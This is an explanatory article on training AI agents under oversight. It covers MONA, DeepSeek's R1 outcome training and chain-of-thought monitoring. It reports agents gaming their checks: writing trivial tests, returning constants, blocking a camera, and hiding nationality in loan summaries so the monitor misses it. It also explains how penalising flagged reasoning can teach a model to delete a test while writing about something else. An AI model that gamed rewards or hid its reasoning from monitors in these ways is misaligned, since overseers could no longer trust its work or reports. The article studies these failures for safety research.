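Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has reason to influence under each training objective. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by setting it directly. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the immediate next state and over the reward and approval for that step, but not over later states and rewards. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over all of them, up to the end of the task.

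The proof uses a diagram in which arrows run from each action, state and reward to whatever it affects. Everitt and colleagues had shown that an agent has a control incentive over something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts, so such a path runs through every later state. MONA removes these paths by not counting any later reward for the current decision.

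The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. It also describes the training objective, but a trained network may have learned something else. If developers give a model a stable character, for example, it might pursue multi-step hacks that its training never rewarded. Even with perfect optimisation, Farquhar and colleagues can't prove that a myopic agent will never carry out such a hack. An agent might take the first step by accident, because that step also scores well on its own, and then be one step from the reward. They argue that this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

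Myopic training can produce an agent that outperforms its overseer. If the approval for a step equals the reward an expert would expect to collect by taking over afterward, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. This is because the agent makes the best available choice at every step, while the expert might not. If the approval comes from a perfect policy, the agent is perfect too. These results require approval that accurately estimates future reward, which is hard for a human overseer to provide.

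### Coding and loan experiments

Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. In both, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward for the second step could influence the first.

The coding experiment resembled the invented example. The agent wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded each test for validity and correctness, but did not grade how much of the problem the tests covered. The code's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and repeated each kind of training with ten random seeds. They also prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because Google had already trained it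 so thoroughly on similar problems that it otherwise had little room to improve.

After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged, which also saved a few characters and so reduced the length penalty. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Later the ordinary agent moved to a more general trick and wrote programs that returned a constant. It earned higher rewards than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent saw in training.

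In this experiment the first-step reward did not favour honest tests, because a repeated trivial test was valid and correct and could get full marks. This resembles the version of the invented example without approval, where both options score 1. The agent did not have to learn to write good tests under MONA, because the model already wrote reasonable ones and nothing in its training pushed it towards worse ones. The result shows that MONA removed a bad incentive, but it is weaker evidence about whether approval can guide an agent towards good plans it wouldn't otherwise have made.

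In the loan experiment, the agent first summarised a synthetic loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The summary was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a frozen Gemini model penalised any mention or hint of it. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

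$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The MONA agent reached roughly this score in five runs. The agent under ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, which should have been possible only by using nationality. Yet the monitor barely penalized either agent's summaries, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality indirectly in its summaries, through wording that the monitor barely penalized.

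In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention it, and still passed the information on indirectly. The researchers think the model tended to avoid the subject before this training, and that this shaped the strategies it tried. The ordinary agent's hidden encoding therefore came from the reward for the final decision, not the monitor's penalty, and the monitor failed to catch it.

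To check whether this was a multi-step hack, the researchers had a separate frozen model make decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did about as well as the agent, so the summaries were exploiting habits that any copy of Gemini might share. Later, the agent did better than the frozen model with the same summaries, because the agent's two steps had adapted to each other.

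### When the approval depends on results

An overseer might try to improve the approval by looking at what happens next. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The agent still trained one step at a time and had no stake in its own later decisions, but hacking returned. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account without explicit mention of it.

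Myopia protects against hacks only if the approval reflects whether a plan looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways to construct approval by how far they depart from this condition. The safest is for the overseer to approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, though this restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Judging a plan is easier than devising and carrying one out, so they expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. Their main experiments used this kind of approval.

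Riskier methods use more information about the outcome. For example, an overseer could set up a prediction market on how well each loan summary will score. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why they expected it to do well. At the extreme, the overseer waits for the real result and bases the approval on it, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

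### The camera gridworld

The third experiment used a toy world that allowed longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and pushes boxes. The designers want it to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects the box and ends the episode. But the agent gets 1 point per box, so it can earn more by pushing one box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes in the hole. The agent loses 0.01 points per step, and an episode lasts up to 50 steps.

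The agent here was a table of values rather than a language model, and the researchers could set how many steps ahead it optimised. This let them move gradually from MONA, which optimises one step ahead, to ordinary reinforcement learning, which optimises through to the end. The approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did what the designers wanted, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera.

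The researchers then added random noise to the approval. The one-step agent failed more often, and agents needed longer horizons to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. Without any approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. But a developer can't use this result to choose a horizon without knowing how complicated the hacks are.

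The contrast also appeared when a neural network replaced the table. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from DeepMind's released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and collected both rewards 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. In another test, the DeepMind researchers applied MONA training to a policy that always hacked, and the hacking stopped. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives rather than only keeping it from discovering the hack.

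The approval in these gridworld runs is unrealistic, since it comes from a policy that already solves the task. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with classifiers trained on sample trajectories to predict whether the agent was behaving as intended or hacking. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly used a single random seed. The study has not been peer reviewed, and it leaves open whether MONA works with learned approval.

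Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways to collude but settled back into competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that MONA removes incentives to set up later rewards in environments where the researchers knew what the hack would be. But the language models took only two steps, and agents that work for hours on realistic tasks are a much harder test. There seem to be few follow-up experiments.

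### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes's main complaint about Karnofsky's loop is its alignment tax, the capability or money that a developer gives up by using a safer training method. He accepts that the tax may have been zero or negative for the systems of 2023, which weren't very good at working things out for themselves. But he expects it to be very high for systems powerful enough to transform the economy.

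Byrnes first describes how strange such a system would be. Most employees who don't care about a project still care a little about what happens next, because they will see their boss again. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine someone who believes that the world will end the moment they send an email, and that their boss will then judge whether sending it seemed like a good idea. They are mildly surprised when the world doesn't end, but they believe the same thing about the next email. This person cares about an email's consequences only to the extent that the boss might foresee them.

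**The auditor lacks context.** Suppose the system is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This could be an excellent idea, but to know that, the auditor would need to understand the current design and a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy. Because the system doesn't have the project's success as a goal, the auditor also has to pick out the one useful proposal among a thousand, or a million, that look similar, rather than just recognise that a proposal is sensible. Byrnes thinks this could require the auditor to redo much of the project.

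The obvious response is to give overseers an AI assistant, which could read the entire project record before each audit. Overseers only audit a small fraction of steps, so they can put a lot of effort into each one. The agent can also explain why it wants to send the email, though Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations make single-step reward hacking more likely. Relying on an assistant raises a problem similar to the prediction market's, because if the assistant understands the project much better than the overseer does, the overseer has to take its word for what the email will achieve.

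Byrnes's standard may also be too strict for language models. It would apply fully to a system whose only information about projects came from audits. A language model starts with a great deal of information about how competent engineers work, so its first suggestion is unlikely to be a random pick from a million plausible emails. Byrnes says his argument assumes a different kind of AI, one that learns mostly through reinforcement, roughly as a brain does, and that readers with other expectations may reach other conclusions. His objection becomes more relevant to language models as developers train them with more reinforcement learning.

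**The auditor can't tell what the system knows.** Suppose the system says it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for a certain kind of laser pulse, and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. It may already know the answer and be asking because auditors like to see caution. Training rewards whatever text scores best, whether or not it is honest. Auditors can judge whether they would be uncertain in the system's place, but the system has spent longer on the project and may have worked out things they haven't. On this view, training can at best produce a system that asks for information an auditor thinks it might need. Byrnes considers that a serious handicap, because finding things out is a large part of getting anything done.

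In this example, a mistake costs $225, and an auditor could reasonably approve most cheap, harmless requests. The problem is more serious when a system needs an expensive experiment to settle a doubt it can't explain. If the auditor refuses, the result is lost, but always agreeing means paying for experiments that teach the system nothing. Better tools for reading a model's internal state would help, but Karnofsky's scheme is meant to work without them.

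**The auditor will reject good moves.** In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant after the game. An overseer who had to approve moves in advance would probably have marked it down. Byrnes argues that process-based supervision rules out good actions that depend on something the system understands and its supervisor doesn't. He thinks careful, AI-assisted audits reduce this loss but don't eliminate it.

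### Whether the cost is worth paying

Farquhar and colleagues agree that move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, but they disagree with Byrnes about how to judge the loss. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. In most tasks the reward only approximates what people want, and overseers often can't tell whether a strange strategy that scores well is a discovery or exploits an error in the reward. Developers who use MONA give up both kinds of strategy in return for stronger evidence that the agent's plans will do what people expect. The trade is worthwhile only if the danger from bad strategies that nobody understands outweighs the benefit of good ones, or if those bad strategies are more likely to emerge in training.

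In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this condition did not yet hold and recommended against training current systems with MONA. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward before the hacking did catastrophic harm, so improving monitoring made more sense. They expected monitoring to become less reliable as agents became more capable, especially if developers trained against the monitor, which they compared to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic that leaves the resistant bacteria behind. They made an exception to their advice against MONA for developers who can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all.

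How well the method works also depends on the size of each step. In the coding experiment, an agent could cheat within the second step alone by writing a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. MONA does not prevent this, so Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps no larger than they can judge accurately. As agents become able to do more in one step, developers have to use smaller steps and approve more of them. The researchers think this could be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, but they do not know how severe.

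The Hugging Face attack somewhat weakens the case for waiting, because MONA is supposed to remove the reward for plans like tampering with records before someone reads them. METR's investigators could still work out much of what had happened from the transcripts, so detection had not failed, but it came after the attack. It is also unclear whether MONA would have helped, because the cause of the agents' behaviour has not been proven.

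## The case for rewarding verified results

MONA gives up strategies that would have worked but that no overseer would have approved in advance. Supporters of outcome feedback would rather keep those strategies, so they let the policy find its own method and put human effort into checking the result. The main public test of this approach is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

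### Why leave the method to the policy

An automatic check takes little effort to run once somebody has written it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run of 10,400 training steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers. If people had marked every reasoning step in those answers, they would have needed about 57 million labels at the rate of Lightman and colleagues' labellers, about 11 per solution, and probably far more because the answers were so long. A process reward model would avoid most of this work, but training would then depend on that model's scores.

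Unlike worked solutions, an answer key also contains no assumptions about how to solve a problem. DeepSeek's researchers point out that people often leave reflection and checking out of the solutions they write, so a model that imitates them may do the same. Their peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), adds that imitating people caps a model's performance at the level of their examples. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol is an earlier example of a system going beyond what people had shown it.

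Human mistakes still affect outcome training, because the policy starts out as a model of human text and has learned many bad habits from it. Outcome feedback discourages the habits that lead to wrong answers.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-weight model trained only to continue text. Developers usually train such a model on examples of good answers before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage for an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers, and gave it no advice on how to reason.

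The reward had two parts with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The accuracy reward was verifiable, computed from an answer key for maths and test cases for code. The format reward depended only on whether the model had put its reasoning in the right place.

DeepSeek's reasoning questions included 26,000 in maths, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. The science questions had four to eight options, so a blind guess would earn full marks for accuracy between an eighth and a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning came before it.

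### How the group update works

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the same group comparison as Bista's worked example. For each question $x$, the policy generates $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$; DeepSeek used $G = 16$. GRPO converts each answer's reward $r_i$ into an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, which replaces $R - b$ in the REINFORCE formula.

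Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format. The format reward is the same for every answer, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. The accuracy rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. These advantages change with the number of right answers.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
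|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success has a large effect, but if the answers are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. *RePO* (2025), which proposes reusing answers from earlier in training, notes that this happens when tasks are too easy or too hard, or when the policy's answers become too similar. Outcome training therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. This may partly explain why the smaller models in DeepSeek's early attempts improved little on contest maths, though the researchers also saw them repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

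GRPO doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as *FIPO* (2026) points out in proposing a variant. If one of the four right answers contains a false statement that didn't affect the result, that statement gets an advantage of +1.73 too.

Rewarding results can still favour good methods over many answers. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers start with a diagram and 3 of those are right, while 8 start with algebra and only 1 is right. The advantages of the diagram answers add up to 3 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about +2.3, and the advantages of the algebra answers add up to about −2.3. Training therefore favours diagrams without anyone having to judge whether a diagram was a good idea.

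Suppose a false remark appears in 2 of the 4 right answers and 6 of the 12 wrong ones. The advantages of these eight answers add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. The remark is equally common in right and wrong answers, so training does nothing to remove it. If it appeared more often in right answers, perhaps because it was part of a shortcut that worked on these questions, training would make it more common.

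The full objective also limits how far the policy moves:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more likely answer $i$ has become since the policy generated it. For a good answer, the objective stops rising once this ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did more to slow the policy's drift than to keep it near its starting point.

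An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gives each token its own signal. It usually needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that such predictions are especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a comparison on maths problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting. It nearly caught up after the researchers changed the setting so that PPO relied less on the second network's predictions when assigning credit to tokens.

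### What R1-Zero learned

Over the course of training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. It reached 86.7% when the DeepSeek researchers sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average for human competitors.

Some of the gain came from letting the model write more. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length jumped. Memorisation is a less likely explanation. The researchers removed matching text from the training data, though they couldn't rule out paraphrases, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after the base model's data ended.

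The model's reasoning also changed. Its answers became steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one transcript, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an equation, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started again.

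DeepSeek takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning strategies that nobody taught the model. The word counts are weaker evidence than the test scores, because longer answers have room for more of these words and a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

The base model's training data may also have included similar reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, the month before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. Its AIME score rose to 22.3% with outcome training, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version. Outcome training can therefore help a model that wasn't trained on the output of reasoning models. The test doesn't show, however, how much of R1-Zero's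 behaviour its base model could already produce.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The reward penalized neither problem because it depended only on the answer and the response's format.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek also tried process reward models during early development. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning them:

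- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- Once a learned model grades the steps, the policy inevitably learns to exploit it. Retraining the grader takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

Lightman and colleagues treat each line as one step, which works less well for reasoning like R1-Zero's, where the model makes false starts and later corrects them. Penalising a false start could discourage the exploration that led to the right answer, but to avoid penalising it, the grader has to recognise which errors the model will go on to fix.

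Learned graders in general can be exploited. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including those that score only outcomes. When it later used one to reward helpful answers, the policy learned to exploit it. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, fell. Part of DeepSeek's argument against process rewards is therefore an argument for checks that don't rely on a neural network.

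The researchers found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search, but thought the benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation. They give no figures for their failed attempts, which they say don't show that the approach can't work. R1 shows that a developer can train a strong reasoner for maths and code without grading steps. Direct comparisons are needed to tell whether step-level rewards would have made it better.

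### The record of end-to-end training

DeepSeek's experience fits a longer history that Ought calls "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Ought admits that the structured systems once common in computer vision and language processing now perform much worse than end-to-end ones, and that nobody knows how to make structured systems competitive on standard benchmarks.

A structured vision system might have one stage that finds edges, another that groups them into shapes, and a third that names the object. The designer decides what each stage passes on, and later stages can't use anything an earlier one has thrown away. End-to-end training adjusts all the stages together, so each can pass on whatever helps with the final result. Grading the lines of a solution may repeat the designer's mistake by insisting on intermediate steps that make sense to people but aren't the best way to reach the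 answer.

DeepSeek ran into a similar problem with tree search, the technique behind AlphaGo. The researchers prompted a model to divide its answers into parts and then searched over possible continuations, guided by a network that estimated how promising each part was. Because text has far more possible continuations than a board game, they limited the search, which could leave the model stuck with mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a good enough network to guide it. Search helped when the model was answering questions, but they couldn't get it to keep improving the model through training.

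This history is good evidence about what works best on benchmarks, which measure results that somebody can check. It is much weaker evidence about what works for the 30-year forecasts and policy decisions that worried Ought, where there is no score to train on.

### What developers mix in practice

DeepSeek used more than checked answers to train R1, the model it released for general use. It first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. In all, it used five kinds of reward.

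| Reward | What computes it | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A program | The final answer or code |
| Format | A program | The layout of the response |
| Language consistency | A word count | The share of the reasoning in the intended language |
| Helpfulness | A learned model | The final summary only |
| Safety | A learned model | The reasoning and the summary |

Two of these depend on the content of the written reasoning, but neither depends on whether a step is correct. Guo and colleagues applied the helpfulness reward only to the final summary so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward left maths performance about the same but made coding slightly worse.

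A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls R1 "quite influential." It is harder to tell how closely other leading companies follow its training method in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have both discussed problems with their reinforcement learning environments, so they clearly use this kind of training on a large scale. But there seems to be no public account of how much of their reward comes from automatic checks, written grading criteria or scores for individual steps.

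### The safety case for specifying outcomes

The usual argument for outcome feedback is that it produces more capable models, but some people also defend it on safety grounds. Human attention is limited, and designing and supervising a complicated process leaves less of it for working out what result the system should achieve. A process made of many understandable parts, such as a large program, can still be hard to understand as a whole. An overseer who knows what outcome a system was trained for, and in what environment, may find its failures easier to predict than those of an equally capable system with thousands of handwritten parts. They can also search automatically for inputs that make it fail.

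Improving a check is also worthwhile because each correction applies to every later attempt. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* describes how researchers built tests for programming contest problems when the contest sites didn't publish their own. They had a model write programs that generated test cases, including large inputs meant to make inefficient solutions run out of time. They discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then chose tests that caught errors in known incorrect solutions.

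This argument is convincing for contest programming, where people can collect both right and wrong solutions in advance. It is less convincing for agents working in the real world, because an overseer could know that an agent learned to pass tests without knowing which of the many ways to pass them it will find.

### When the policy games the check

Capable systems find ways to pass a check without doing the job, as METR's findings on cheating show, and this is the most common objection to outcome feedback. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to fix the check. If an agent deletes a failing test, the developer can keep the tests where the agent can't change them. The developer can also use a separate monitor that looks for cheating but doesn't affect the reward.

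These repairs work for exploits that somebody notices, so the developer has to find each new one before training has reinforced it too much. A more capable policy is likely to find subtler exploits. But process graders have weaknesses too, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that a simple program is harder to exploit than a learned grader, at least for questions with short, definite answers.

### When there is nothing to check

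Many tasks have no answer key, and others take too long to check often. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model. On AIME, where checking is almost instant, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%. For writing and other tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied mainly on examples prepared with human help, and did only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* similarly contrasts maths and code, which have verifiable answers, with readers' preferences, which are subjective.

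One way to extend outcome feedback to such tasks is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies to each answer. The grader is usually another language model. If $c_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

For a question about iron supplements, a rubric might give 3 points for correctly reporting what randomised trials found, 2 for describing who took part in them, and 1 for mentioning side effects. An answer that reports the findings and the side effects but not the participants would get 4/6, or about 0.67. Someone has to write the criteria, but the criteria can be specific to the question, and the grader makes several narrow judgments instead of one broad one.

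DeepSeek's researchers found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a reference, but that this didn't extend well to long or open-ended writing. Their helpfulness reward resembled a rubric but was less specific. They asked DeepSeek-V3 which of two answers was better, telling it to consider helpfulness, relevance and concision, and trained a reward model on 66,000 such comparisons. They had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times in random order, dropped pairs where the verdict was close, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers. The policy still learned to exploit the reward, and the researchers used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. Specific criteria are probably harder to satisfy with empty text than a general request for helpfulness, but a language model applying a rubric is still a learned grader.

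Rubrics also blur the distinction between process and outcome feedback. A rubric for a 30-year forecast can't include whether the forecast came true, but it can include whether the forecaster considered past cases, explained their assumptions and gave sensible probabilities. These criteria judge how the forecaster reached the conclusion, so supporters of outcome feedback who turn to rubrics for the tasks Ought cared about most end up supervising the process.

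## The case for reading the reasoning without grading it

Some researchers would rather use a model's reasoning as evidence than try to improve it with a rubric, such as one that grades how a forecaster reached a conclusion. They would reward only results and have a monitor, usually another language model, read the chain of thought for signs that the model is cheating or planning to. The monitor can block an action or alert a person, but the training algorithm never uses its verdict.

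A developer can't leave reasoning ungraded and also apply process supervision to the same text, because a process reward model scores the lines of reasoning. The conflict with MONA is smaller, because an overseer can approve a proposed email or a set of tests without reading the thinking that came before it.

### How a grade spoils the evidence

Suppose again that a coding agent has to fix a program that fails one of its tests, and that an honest fix works 40% of the time while deleting the test always works. A monitor reads the chain of thought and outputs $M$, which is 1 if the text reveals cheating and 0 otherwise. The developer can subtract $M$ from the reward or leave it out.

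| Behaviour | Reward for the result alone | Result minus $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Try an honest fix | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Delete the test and say so | 1 | 0 |
| Delete the test and write about leap years | 1 | 1 |

If the reward depends only on the result, deleting the test earns the most, however the model describes the deletion in its reasoning. A model that usually plans in plain words will probably continue to do so, and the monitor can catch it. Once the developer subtracts a penalty $M$ for reasoning that the monitor flags, the model earns the most by deleting the test and writing about something else. The penalty works as intended only if the model never tries that combination, or if a separate check catches the deletion.

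*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that directly supervising a model's written reasoning may make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. It cites an OpenAI experiment led by Bowen Baker. The paper is the main joint statement of this position, and its 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

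### Why ungraded reasoning might be informative

Leaving the reasoning alone is only useful if it contains something worth reading. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that it does.

One reason the written reasoning can be informative is that models need it for some tasks. Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which information passes upward through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers again only if the model writes it down and reads it back, so a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Models learn from human writing first and tend to use words as people do, though they could in principle use them as a private code.

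The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their thinking even when they don't have to. Models that exploit a flawed reward, for example, have written things like "Let's hack". The tendency to write out thinking is a habit, so further training could remove it.

Neither reason guarantees that a monitor will find the reasoning that reveals harmful behavior. A model could write down only harmless reasoning and do the rest internally, and some harmful actions require little reasoning. The paper recommends monitoring only as an addition to other safety methods.

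Models could lose readable reasoning even if nobody grades it. Heavy training on outcomes might let the text drift away from ordinary English. Training the final answer to please a reader can also affect the reasoning, because the same weights usually produce both. New architectures might let models reason at length internally, without words.

### What developers have said they will do

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought, which leaves room for weak or indirect pressure. OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, are more concrete. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI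 expects to revise the guidelines.

A rule about what graders can see is easier to check than a rule about how much training pressure on the reasoning is too much. It also guards against accidents. A review by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses how graders had access to the reasoning in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. DeepSeek would have broken such a rule when it trained R1, because its safety reward model read the reasoning as well as the final summary.

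An equivalent public rule from Anthropic or Google DeepMind is harder to find. Employees of both companies are among the joint paper's senior authors, but they signed as individuals. The paper also stops short of proposing a ban. It suggests that some forms of process supervision could plausibly make models much safer, and that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. It recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

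### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. This depends on both the agent, which has to write down the relevant information, and the monitor, which has to interpret it correctly.

Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model doing long multiplication leaves the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its reasoning. The reasoning doesn't fully record the computation, but any monitor that knows this product can still follow it. OpenAI prefers to measure monitorability partly because complete faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure.

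OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process.** Experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to tell which one the model used.
- **Outcome property.** Researchers can measure some property of the result reliably, such as whether the code cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

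Each yields a true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and a true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases that it clears. The score is the square of their geometric mean:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

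An intervention evaluation takes more work, because researchers first have to establish that the hint did anything. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times as usual and 30 times with a hint that the answer is C. It picks C in 6 of the ordinary runs and 21 of the hinted ones. The estimated effect of the hint is

$$\widehat{TE} = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0 = \frac{21}{30} - \frac{6}{30} = 0.5.$$

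Small samples can produce an apparent effect by luck. If researchers kept only the questions with large effects and scored the monitor on the same runs, they would be selecting for that luck. Guan and colleagues therefore split the runs at random, using 18 hinted and 18 ordinary runs to decide whether the question qualifies and the other 12 of each to score the monitor. Say C appears in 13 of the 18 hinted runs and 4 of the 18 ordinary ones. The effect is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.14, so the question qualifies because the effect is more than 1.96 standard errors.

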